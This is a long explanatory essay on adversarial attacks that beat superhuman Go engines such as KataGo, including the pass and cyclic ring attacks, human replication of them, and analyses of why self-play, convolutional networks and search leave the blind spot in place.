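The adversary started against weak opponents because it would have learned slowly by playing only the strongest ones. Its opponents were KataGo networks, which KataGo's developers publish from every stage of training. For the pass attack, the adversary trained against a sequence of six networks, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It moved on to the next, stronger network whenever it won more than half its games.

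The cyclic adversary trained in 28 stages against progressively stronger victims. The first victim was a much earlier network, and stage 11 used the strongest network, still without search. Later stages kept that network and increased its search, mostly by doubling, from 2 visits to 131,072. In these later stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

### The pass attack

The first adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the victim took at least 15,881, so the adversary needed about 0.13% as much compute. Using 600 visits per move, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

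The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It then places a few stones in KataGo's area, where any human would consider them dead, and passes. KataGo, apparently far ahead, also passes, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its corner, while the stray stones keep KataGo from scoring the empty points in its huge area. KataGo's more lenient version of the rules doesn't help, because the stones around that area aren't yet pass-alive.

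Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last stone, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game. KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by 86. The adversary's value head predicted a 98.6% chance that the adversary would win, almost exactly the true rate, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions, although KataGo's had not.

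#### Was this a real defeat?

Many Go players did not think these games counted as defeats for KataGo. Several commenters on LessWrong, under the heading *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, objected that KataGo had won by any rules that people use. They argued that two human players would agree that the stray stones were dead, or play on until that was clear, and that the attackers had claimed victory by changing the scoring. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the same objection in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, writing that the adversary still loses "based on realistic judgments".

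One of the researchers behind the attack replied in the thread that KataGo had trained under these rules. The network receives the rule set as part of its input, and KataGo would not have won the sample games under any area-scoring rule set it has ever supported. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. One critic checked the definition of a pass-alive group and withdrew his claim that the rules differed from those in training. However, David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that this rule set made up only a few per cent of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting variants that differ only in details irrelevant here.

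The author also argued that distillation should have taught KataGo's policy head not to pass. The head is trained to imitate the search, and with a little search KataGo finds that passing loses and plays on. Another commenter accepted that KataGo could in principle have learned this, but suspected that such positions had come up too rarely in training. He also denied that the error was worth fixing, since the policy head's job is to suggest moves to the search, which catches it. On both accounts, the amplified player (KataGo with search) avoids a mistake that the distilled player (the policy head alone) makes.

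How much search KataGo needs to avoid the mistake was also briefly disputed. The first version of the work, a 2022 workshop paper also called *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported that the adversary won more than half its games even when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman. A LessWrong commenter said that Wu could reproduce the blunder in the policy head alone, but that it vanished with even a tiny amount of search. Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to normal match play, and their results largely agree with Wu's. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with the sampling search and 88% with the recursive one. At 16 visits the recursive version won only 8%, and at 32 or more the attack failed.

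In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) argued that the pass attack is interesting for machine learning whatever the rules. KataGo has no built-in notion of how people play, so they considered it largely luck that the weakness doesn't appear under human rules, and they suggested that the same luck may explain why nobody had noticed it for years. This is a fair defence of the attack as a finding about neural networks, but a Go player would still want to know whether KataGo can be beaten under human rules. The researchers addressed that question better by removing the loophole and attacking again.

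#### The patch

Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo's code that prevents it from passing until its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. The patched engine was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched engine.

The patch also stopped cruder attacks. Wang and colleagues had written a few simple programs by hand, including one that plays random moves near the edge of the board and one that plays random moves anywhere. None of them did well against the patched engine. Against unpatched KataGo without search, the edge program won 45% of its games as White, usually because of komi. An older KataGo network lost every game to both programs.

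But the patch created a new weakness. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its stones. Both sides should leave the area alone, which late in the game can mean passing. The patched engine isn't allowed to pass, so it plays into the seki and loses its group. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such positions consistently. It lost to the unpatched engine, so Wang and colleagues did not count it as an attack on KataGo itself.

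### The cyclic attack

An adversary trained from random weights against the patched engine learned a different strategy. Its training took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Much of that went to the final stages of training, when the victim's long searches increased the compute needed for each game. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with 57 million for its victim.

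| Adversary (600 visits) | Victim | Victim's search | Games won by adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | KataGo | None | 1,047 of 1,048 (99.9%) |
| Pass | Patched KataGo | None | 0 of 1,000 |
| Cyclic | Patched KataGo | None | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Cyclic | KataGo | None | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Cyclic | Patched KataGo | 4,096 visits | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Cyclic | KataGo | 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |

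The adversary did slightly better against the unpatched engine than against the patched one, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch. It won by capturing stones, not on a scoring technicality.

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues estimated that it passes the best professionals at about 128 visits. They put its rating at 512 visits near 4,500, on a list where the top human was rated 3,845. These figures come from a chain of comparisons between engines, and they assume that a rating earned against some opponents predicts results against others. That assumption fails badly for the adversary, but there is no sign that it fails among ordinary strong players. The attack also won most of its games against victims using far more than 4,096 visits.

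An attacker who wants a higher success rate needs more compute. After 750 GPU-days of training, about 5% of the compute used to train KataGo, the adversary won 65% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%. The remaining thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points at this level of search. In Christiano's terms, these amounts of compute measure KataGo's security. They are upper limits, because a better method might find the same weakness with less compute.

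#### A game, stage by stage

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical win against the patched engine, which used 1,600 search visits per move. The engine played Black and the adversary played White.

The adversary plays badly from the start. By move 9 it is behind, and the victim estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human playing Black would also expect to win.

At move 20, the adversary begins a manoeuvre that recurs throughout its games. It gives up a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead. Elsewhere it plays on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to the victim. The expert suspected that this helps the adversary later, because the victim is so strong in the centre that it can ignore many of the moves played there, as it would be right to do in ordinary games.

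At move 74, the adversary starts to use its dead stones, which the victim has surrounded. Over the next hundred moves or so, the victim's surrounding stones join into a ring, while the adversary builds a wall outside it. The ring now has enemy stones both inside and outside it, and it does not have two eyes.

The victim could still have saved the ring at any point up to move 189 and won by a huge margin. The saving moves were so simple that the expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might find them. The victim played elsewhere, and White trapped the ring with move 189. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no way to make up the loss.

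In most games that the adversary wins, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% until very late and often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo's value head therefore gives almost no warning of the loss. The adversary's own estimate changes much more slowly and is less confident. Wu suspected that KataGo's network misjudges loop-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal play.

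The adversary wins and loses by large margins. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records on the project's website, shows it beating the engine at 4,096 visits by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and losing by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives away most of the board to set up the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

Wang and colleagues also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, the adversary induced the victim to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In six, the victim broke through the encirclement, but usually with moves that also made sense as routine tidying up, so it may not have detected the threat. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't, partly because its sampling search assumes that the victim will play straight from its policy head and leave the ring undefended. The search therefore gives capture no urgency.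 The real victim also searches, and in some of these games it saved the ring. The recursive search found the right move in such cases.

#### How the strategy developed

The researchers gave the adversary no information about rings, and they learned of the weakness only after training had uncovered it. To see where the strategy came from, their expert sampled games from different points in the adversary's training. Early on, the adversary beat weak KataGo networks by exploiting miscounted liberties in many kinds of positions, with no plan that he could identify.

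After about 220 million training steps, the adversary began luring the victim into building one huge group with few liberties. It surrounded the group with stones in atari and with kos, places where the two sides can capture and recapture a single stone. The victim often lost the group by filling one of its own last two liberties. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Ring attacks became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million steps, but it didn't learn to set traps enough moves in advance to beat a searching victim until nearly 500 million.

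As the adversary improved against the latest KataGo network, it did worse against one of the earliest networks. The expert thought that the early network understood the traps no better than the latest one, but played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save its group.

In January 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that their adversary won more than 77% of games against KataGo using enough search to be superhuman. They then improved the adversary, and the final version of their paper reported a win rate above 97%.

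### Why this isn't just better Go

The adversary is a beginner at Go, but it wins 97.3% of its games against a superhuman engine. On the Elo scale, a player with that win rate should be about 620 points stronger than its opponent, which would make the adversary by far the best Go player in the world.

Tony Wang, the lead author and a novice at Go, played two games against each adversary. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, gives the scores. He beat the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass-adversary by 253.5 and 314.5. Wang and colleagues then put the cyclic-adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games against the public, and the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. (Kyu ranks count down towards 1 as players improve, and the stronger dan ranks come after them.)

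The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. The evidence that KataGo beats professionals is partly indirect. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo.

This argument has one gap, because even against people, the adversary's search assumed that its opponent would move like KataGo without search. It might have done better with an accurate model of each human opponent. Wang and colleagues doubted the improvement would be large, because their adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo. The games support this doubt, since a player who must capture a huge ring to make up for bad moves everywhere else will lose to anyone who defends the ring.

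### Other engines and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested it without further training (zero-shot transfer) against two other superhuman engines at full strength. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Its search still simulated KataGo, so it repeatedly mispredicted its opponents' moves.

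These win rates are low and based on few wins. For ELF OpenGo, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Still, even the best human players almost never beat these engines, and a player of novice strength never should. The results show that the other engines have some version of the weakness, but not how serious it is. A low win rate could mean either that the engine is more robust or that the adversary was trained to exploit a different one.

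A human attacker settled this. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the cyclic attack himself, with no help from a computer during play. He described three steps:

1. Place a group of stones for the engine to surround, so that its own stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine starts to defend.

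Throughout, the attacker must also hold enough of the board elsewhere that capturing the ring decides the game.

Pelrine beat Leela Zero playing at 100,000 visits per move, and *Human games* records that he also won 6 of 9 games against it at 4,096 visits. He also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits, when it was using a newly released network that Wu had trained for a tournament. In that game, he had the inner group in place by move 36, and at move 95 he made closing the ring KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

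Pelrine played his largest set of games on the Go server KGS, against a version of KataGo called JBXKata005. Someone outside the team ran the bot, and it was the strongest one available on the server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine handicap stones, which go on the board before play begins, and won each time. With nine stones, a human professional would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

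Other players have since repeated the attack. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, lists Sai, Golaxy, FineArt, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo among the engines that have lost to it. Wu independently confirmed both the pass attack and the cyclic attack. He later added ring positions to KataGo's training, and the team then had to retrain its adversary to win again.

The human wins show that the adversary had found a general strategy, not a memorised sequence of moves or a delicate arrangement of stones, since a person can carry it out from different openings and against different engines. They also weaken the assumption that an attacker needs access to the victim's network, because Pelrine did not need to query it. An attacker who can study one open system may be able to use what they learn against a similar closed one.

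### Independent evidence

Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind had reached a similar result with a different engine. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), they trained an approximate best response, a program that learns to do as well as it can against one fixed opponent. The opponent was an exact reproduction of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. The attacker won 90% of its Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

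Both methods use AlphaZero-style training, include the victim's policy in the attacker's search, and increase the amount of search the victim does step by step. Wang and colleagues also varied the victim's network, and they found their main attack by patching a first weakness and starting again.

The strengths of the attacked engines are harder to compare. AlphaZero is proprietary, and this copy had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues made three indirect estimates of its strength at 800 visits, using other programs as intermediaries. The estimates ranged from about the 300th-best player in the world to slightly above Lee Sedol. It is therefore unclear whether this copy was superhuman, whereas KataGo at 4,096 visits clearly was.

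Gleave and colleagues regard the two results as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. Two teams found different exploits in separately trained engines, so a bug in KataGo's code is unlikely to be the cause. But both engines learned by self-play and use the same general kind of network, so the results don't show which of these causes the vulnerability.

#### Positions with extra stones

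Lan and colleagues altered positions from recorded games instead of playing games against the engine. They added one or two meaningless stones, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side. They counted a position only if analysis by a strong KataGo with 800 visits showed that the added stones barely changed either side's chance of winning and that the engine under test now made a serious error. The test resembles attacks on image classifiers, in which a change that means nothing to a person changes the program's answer.

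In 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, adding two stones was enough to make KataGo with 50 visits badly misjudge who was winning in 58% of the games and choose a losing move in 68%. (The paper's abstract gives 58% as the figure for losing moves.) Three amateur players checked 100 of the altered positions from all the experiments, and in 90% of them could quickly confirm that the added stones were meaningless. They recognised every losing move by a network without search as a mistake, but only 70% of those by engines with search, whose errors were subtler.

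Many of these errors occurred because the engines relied on the most recent move. If that move is a pointless stone, the network can fail to respond to an urgent fight. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy over two orders of the same moves, the success rate of the attack with one added stone against KataGo's policy head fell from 84% to 58%.

Wang and colleagues considered the set-up unrealistic because the altered history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could force an opponent to play such moves could force it to resign instead. Lan and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation, that they had no systematic way to lead an engine into the positions they had found. They suggested training an agent to do so and called it an open problem. The cyclic-adversary does this using only legal moves, although it leads KataGo into a different kind of position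 from theirs.

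## Why did self-play training leave the blind spot in place?

The rules of Go determine the winner of every training game, but this doesn't guarantee that self-play will correct every mistake, because each result reflects only how the two players played, and both use the same network. A network that overrates ring groups does too little to defend its own rings or attack its opponent's. Most of the rings therefore survive, and the results seem to confirm that rings are safe.

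This is the leading explanation for KataGo's blind spot. A rival explanation is that convolutional networks, which most strong Go engines used, judge groups from local patterns. Experiments with other kinds of network suggest that convolution makes the weakness worse but isn't its only cause. They also suggest that large rings hardly ever appear in the training games, which both explanations require.

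### Self-play value and best-response value

Let $\pi$ stand for the way KataGo plays, network and search together, and $z$ for the result of a game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a position $s$, the value head's training targets average out to

$$V_{\text{self}}(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,z \mid s,\ \pi \text{ against } \pi\,]$$

which is KataGo's expected result when a copy of KataGo plays the other side. Its expected result against the most damaging opponent is

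$$V_{\text{BR}}(s) = \min_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}[\,z \mid s,\ \pi \text{ against } \rho\,]$$

where $\rho$ ranges over all possible opponents and BR stands for best response. A copy of KataGo is one of those opponents, so the second value can't be higher than the first. It can be much lower, and an attacker profits from the positions where it is.

In a hypothetical position, Black has a ring that White can capture, and Black would do nothing to stop it. White tries the capture in 2% of self-play games and wins those games, while Black wins the other 98%. The training target for Black's chance of winning is therefore 0.98, although its chance against a best response is 0.

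These figures become 0.96 and −1 on the scale from −1 to +1 that AlphaGo Zero's loss function uses. A value head that outputs 0.96 has an average squared error of about 0.08 over these games, while one that outputs −1 has an error of 3.92, about 50 times as large. If the network did come to output −1, the correct value against an attacker, gradient descent would push it back toward 0.96.

The policy head then learns from a search that relies on these values. When the search tries the first move of the capture, the network gives White a 2% chance of winning. The search therefore gives the move few visits, the policy head learns to assign it a low probability, and White tries the capture even less often in later games. A move that saves the ring seems to raise Black's chance of winning from 98% to 100% at most, so the search barely distinguishes it from dozens of other moves. The search would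 correct the estimate only if it reached the capture.

Random exploration is unlikely to uncover the capture, which takes several moves in a row. If White needs five odd-looking moves before the search can find the capture, and noise produces each of them one time in 50, the full sequence would come up about once in 300 million attempts.

The example assumes that the ring is already on the board, which is unusual. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong explainer of the attack, KataGo's creator David Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case turns up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. If 0.1% of KataGo's 57 million training games had contained such a ring, and White had captured it in 2% of those, only about 1,100 training games would have included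 the capture of a large ring.

KataGo's developers knew that self-play leaves gaps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Some of these positions cover the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening that engines used to misplay. This works only for weaknesses that somebody has already noticed. Wei Dai's doubt about red teams applies here, since a self-play opponent has the same abilities as the player it is testing.

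### What theory promises

Game theory gives some reason to expect self-play to remove blind spots. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't be exploited. Wang and colleagues cite proofs, the oldest from 1951, that idealised forms of self-play converge to such an equilibrium.

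The 1951 procedure is called fictitious play. In each round, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who answers only the opponent's latest move will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. If both players answer the whole history instead, the shares of the three moves in that history approach one-third each, which is the equilibrium. Games in which strategies beat each other in a cycle are called non-transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues, whose 2019 work Wang and colleagues cite, showed that plain self-play may fail to converge in such games.

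In Go, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, neither player hides anything, so every position has a definite result under perfect play and a perfect player never needs to randomise. A program that kept a separate record for every position and visited all of them repeatedly could work out the right values backwards from finished games. Any rock-paper-scissors circle in Go must therefore involve players who make mistakes.

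KataGo's training departs from these ideal conditions in several ways:

- **It doesn't compute best responses.** Fictitious play needs an exact best response in every round. KataGo's search only improves on the policy head's suggestion, and the same network supplies the values that guide it.
- **It forgets old opponents.** KataGo plays against its current self and trains on a sliding window of recent data. Tseng and colleagues' figures show how narrow this window is. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from 2.9 billion training examples in all, but the window held only 68 million at the end, or about 2.3%.
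- **It can't visit every position.** The network has to extend what it has learned to positions it has never met, and nothing in the convergence proofs guarantees that it will do so correctly.
- **It stops.** The proofs describe what happens in the limit of endless play.

Some researchers therefore found the attack unsurprising. In the LessWrong thread, Tony Wang quoted the view that the failure of naive self-play to produce unexploitable players is "textbook level material". Others had reason to expect KataGo to be an exception. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger. On this view, self-play might cycle between strategies early in training, but by KataGo's level a better player should do better against every opponent.

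Wang and colleagues treat their adversary as evidence against that expectation, since it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. The expectation may still be largely true of strong players, because the adversary is a novice by ordinary standards and nobody has found a circle of this kind among ordinary strong players. But if strong players rank consistently against one another, a program will learn little from their games about an opponent who plays badly everywhere except in one kind of fight. KataGo's self-play opponents were all ordinary. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing a single opponent of the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck with a rule for judging groups that fails on rings.

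### What the victim's network computes

If self-play trained KataGo to treat rings as safe, its value head should predict a high chance of winning even when a ring is about to be captured. This is consistent with its forecasts, which often stay above 99% until one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues also scored these predictions with cross-entropy. The score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual result, so higher scores are worse. A 99% forecast of a win scores 4.6 if the game is lost, while an even forecast scores 0.69. In games that the adversary won, the victim's forecasts were worse than in ordinary self-play for most of the game. They came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end, and games often continue long after the ring has been captured. In some games the forecast swung wildly before settling on a loss, as it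 did in one game during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272.

A network never trained on such positions might have given a less confident forecast. KataGo's confidence is consistent with a value head trained on many games in which the player with this much territory went on to win. If that is the cause, the forecast would be accurate for a game between two copies of KataGo, but it is wrong for the game in progress. Confidence alone doesn't establish the cause, however, because a network that miscounted the ring's liberties would be just as confident.

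Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, taken from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best moves or which groups were alive or dead, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The researchers found the same effect with a simple position they built by hand.

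They then compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each layer has 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. The activations for the ring position and the broken ring were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels differed in the hand-built pair, and less strongly in a pair where the ring was safe. As a control, the researchers altered a position in which the ring was already broken, and they saw nothing unusual in those channels.

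So the network responds specifically to the closing of the ring, and a general tendency to overestimate its chances when far ahead can't fully explain the misjudgement. Wu reached a similar conclusion by editing positions. The misjudgement went away when he broke the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded, and whether the ring's liberties lay inside or outside made no difference.

The layer 26 result is less informative about where the error begins. Other measurements showed versions of KataGo diverging on ring positions from about layer 16, and more clearly from layers 21 and 22, so Wang and colleagues say the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause. They compared activations without altering them, so they can't say whether changing those channels would correct the evaluation. Other work on how Go networks work internally has concentrated on different skills. *Inside the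 mind of a superhuman Go model*, for example, studies how Leela Zero reads ladders, which are chases that zigzag across the board.

The same analysis included versions of KataGo from before and after Wu added ring positions to its training. The seven earlier versions, spanning about 1.5 billion training steps, had similar activations on a ring position. The two later versions had trained for only about 500 million more steps, with rings included, but their activations differed much more. Ordinary self-play evidently did little to change how the network handled rings.

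### Earlier and later networks

Training might still remove weaknesses steadily, even if it is slow to reach this one. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary, at different stages of its training, against three versions of KataGo playing without search: a very early network (cp39), one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training (cp127), and the latest.

Attacks that worked on the latest network also worked well on cp127 but did not work well on cp39. An attack that the adversary learned early on against cp39 did poorly against both later networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own vulnerabilities.

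The later networks resisted the early attack on miscounted liberties, so training did remove flaws. It is less clear that training added the ring flaw, because cp39 still lost a fair number of games to the later attack and seems to have avoided losing the others because it habitually made needless defensive moves.

Self-play plausibly explains why this habit disappeared. In the invented example above, a move that saves the ring gains at most two percentage points against a copy that seldom attacks. A player that takes territory instead will usually do better against such an opponent. Each such improvement makes the engine stronger in ordinary games but easier to trap.

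Nothing in the self-play loop would detect that a network had dropped a useful precaution. Such a network could easily pass AlphaGo Zero's test against the previous best network. The checkpoint results raise a concern about the induction argument behind IDA, because a step can improve the property that the developers measure while removing a protection that nobody knew was there.

### Do convolutional networks judge groups too locally?

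Wu's explanation puts more weight on the network. A convolutional network updates each point on the board from a small neighbourhood, usually a 3×3 square, so information travels one point per layer. To count a long group's liberties, the network must pass partial counts from stone to stone.

Wu described how the network could miscount a group's liberties. At one stone, it might take a count of three liberties from the east, add one, and pass four to the west. Another count travels the other way. If the group is shaped like a line or a branching tree, the total includes each liberty once. In a ring, the count comes back to where it started and can go round again. In a hypothetical ring of 20 stones with six liberties, a second lap would bring the count to 12, making the group look much harder to capture than it is.

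Programmers make the same mistake when their code walks through a group and adds up liberties without recording where it has already been. The correct procedure needs extra memory, and the faulty one gives the right answer whenever there is no large ring. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they come up constantly and a few layers can recognise the whole shape. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution combined with scarce data was the main reason for the blind spot, even if he had the details wrong.

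The LessWrong explainer expressed doubt that this was the full explanation, since KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which the liberties lie inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so his explanation predicts KataGo's success on them. He also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another replication of DeepMind's method), and all three badly misjudged rings. That result fits either explanation, because all these engines combine convolution with self-play.

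#### A vision transformer trained by self-play

Tseng and colleagues separated the two by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo with a vision transformer. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2×2 points and lets each patch draw on information from every other patch within a single layer, including patches on the far side of a ring. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

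The transformer network trained only on games played by transformers, so it couldn't pick up a convolutional engine's habits from its data. Training began with a four-layer network and moved to eight and then 16 layers. Each larger network first learned from its smaller predecessors' games and then played its own. The whole run took 563 V100 GPU-days, a small fraction of the compute used to train KataGo.

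With enough search, the resulting player was very strong. Tseng and colleagues estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached on the same list. With 65,536 visits, the estimate rose to 3,974. A version on the KGS server played 1,000 ranked games and rose to ninth place, and it won two of three games against professionals. Any margin it has over the best humans is much smaller than KataGo's.

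The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the new engine at 512 visits. As with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the rate is low but shows that the weakness is there. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary for another 409 GPU-days against the transformer. The improved adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against at most 2,048. It still won by capturing rings, but the groups inside them were smaller and the boards were more crowded. A human expert repeated the attack.

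The attacker's extra training used about 73% as much computation as the transformer's entire training. That is a far larger share than the 14% that the original attack on KataGo needed, mainly because the transformer took relatively little computation to train. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but it is less informative about how much computation an attacker would need to exploit one trained as long as KataGo.

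More training might not have helped. The transformer became vulnerable early in training, and its vulnerability showed no sign of falling as it got stronger. Tseng and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small convolutional network trained for comparison. That network also lost heavily to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the attack was not specific to transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

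A network with only 16 layers might be too shallow to analyse a full-sized board. If so, the transformer should do better on small boards, where a ring is shorter. But the adversary could still beat it on a 13×13 board, and Tseng and colleagues built a ring on an 11×11 board that the transformer misjudged even with 512 visits. They doubt that a few more layers would help, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would.

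The transformer still had KataGo's input features and output heads, and it learned from the same kind of self-play. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, but allow that the fault may lie with deep learning more generally. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the strategic dynamics of Go as another possible cause. Go can't be the whole cause, however, because human amateurs have no trouble saving a ring.

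#### Networks trained on human games

A different experiment removed self-play and kept convolution. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server. One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other replaced three of them with transformer blocks.

Ju and colleagues tested both networks against the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring, playing each opening 30 times. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid. They also had each network predict who would own the ring's stones at the end. On a scale where 4 means a confident wrong answer for every stone, the average error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Ladders also require a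 view of the whole board, and the hybrid predicted their outcome correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

The architecture made a large difference even with the same training data, which supports part of Wu's explanation. It doesn't show that the hybrid is safe, because the adversary had trained only against KataGo and couldn't adapt to the hybrid. The transformer in Tseng and colleagues' experiment also lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but further training made the adversary more successful.

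The convolutional network learned from the games of strong human players, who know how to capture a vulnerable ring. The results of those games would not have taught it that rings are safe, yet it still misjudged them. Self-play is therefore not necessary for the flaw, and a shortage of examples seems to be enough to produce it. But self-play helps explain why the flaw lasts through tens of millions of games, since neither copy plays toward the positions that would expose it.

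One commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that architecture and training could both be responsible. If rings in general are hard for a network to learn, it may learn a series of partial solutions, each vulnerable to a new attack.

Wu's first results from adding rings to the training games support the idea that the scarcity of rings matters. He started a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions that already contained a ring, and within two months KataGo's judgement of many such positions had changed dramatically. The network was still convolutional and still playing against itself, but both sides could learn something about capturing rings once they were on the board. Wu noted that some kinds of ring were proving harder to learn than others.

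## Does more search remove the weakness?

More search makes KataGo harder to beat with the cyclic attack, but nobody has found an amount that makes it safe from the attack. At ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of its games to the original cyclic adversary. Search is the amplification step of the training loop, and it is supposed to correct the network's mistakes. It corrects some easily, such as the one behind the pass attack, which stops working at 32 visits. Mistakes about the ring-shaped groups in the cyclic attack are harder to correct, because the search uses the network's own outputs to choose which moves to examine.

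### Unlimited search and practical search

Given unlimited time, MCTS should find the best move in any position. Under the PUCT rule, the exploration bonus for a neglected move keeps growing while the search visits other moves, so the search eventually returns to every move with a prior above zero. It therefore reaches every line of play, and the results of finished games come to outweigh the network's estimates. Kocsis and Szepesvári gave a guarantee of this kind in 2006 for UCT, an older search rule that PUCT resembles. However, *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) points out that their guarantee assumes the search very rarely does much worse than expected, which is unlikely to hold in general.

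The guarantee also puts no limit on how long the search will take. Suppose a move has a prior of one in a thousand and an estimated value 0.2 below the favourite's on the scale from −1 to +1. With KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1, the search first tries the move after about 33,000 visits to that position, and tries it for the tenth time after about 3.3 million.

The delays multiply when the search needs several unlikely moves in a row. Suppose the network misjudges a ring until four particular moves have been played, and each of those moves receives 5% of the visits at the position before it. The share of all visits that reach the end of the line is

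$$0.05^4 = 0.00000625$$

A search of 4,096 visits sends 0.03 visits there on average, so only about one search in forty would reach the capture. A search of ten million visits sends about 60, which is enough to start correcting the estimate, since the position before the fourth move has had 1,250 visits and the capture stands out among the moves available there. The correction must then pass back through the three earlier moves before it can change what KataGo plays. In a real search the shares would change as results came in, but the example shows why a thousandfold increase in search can make so little difference.

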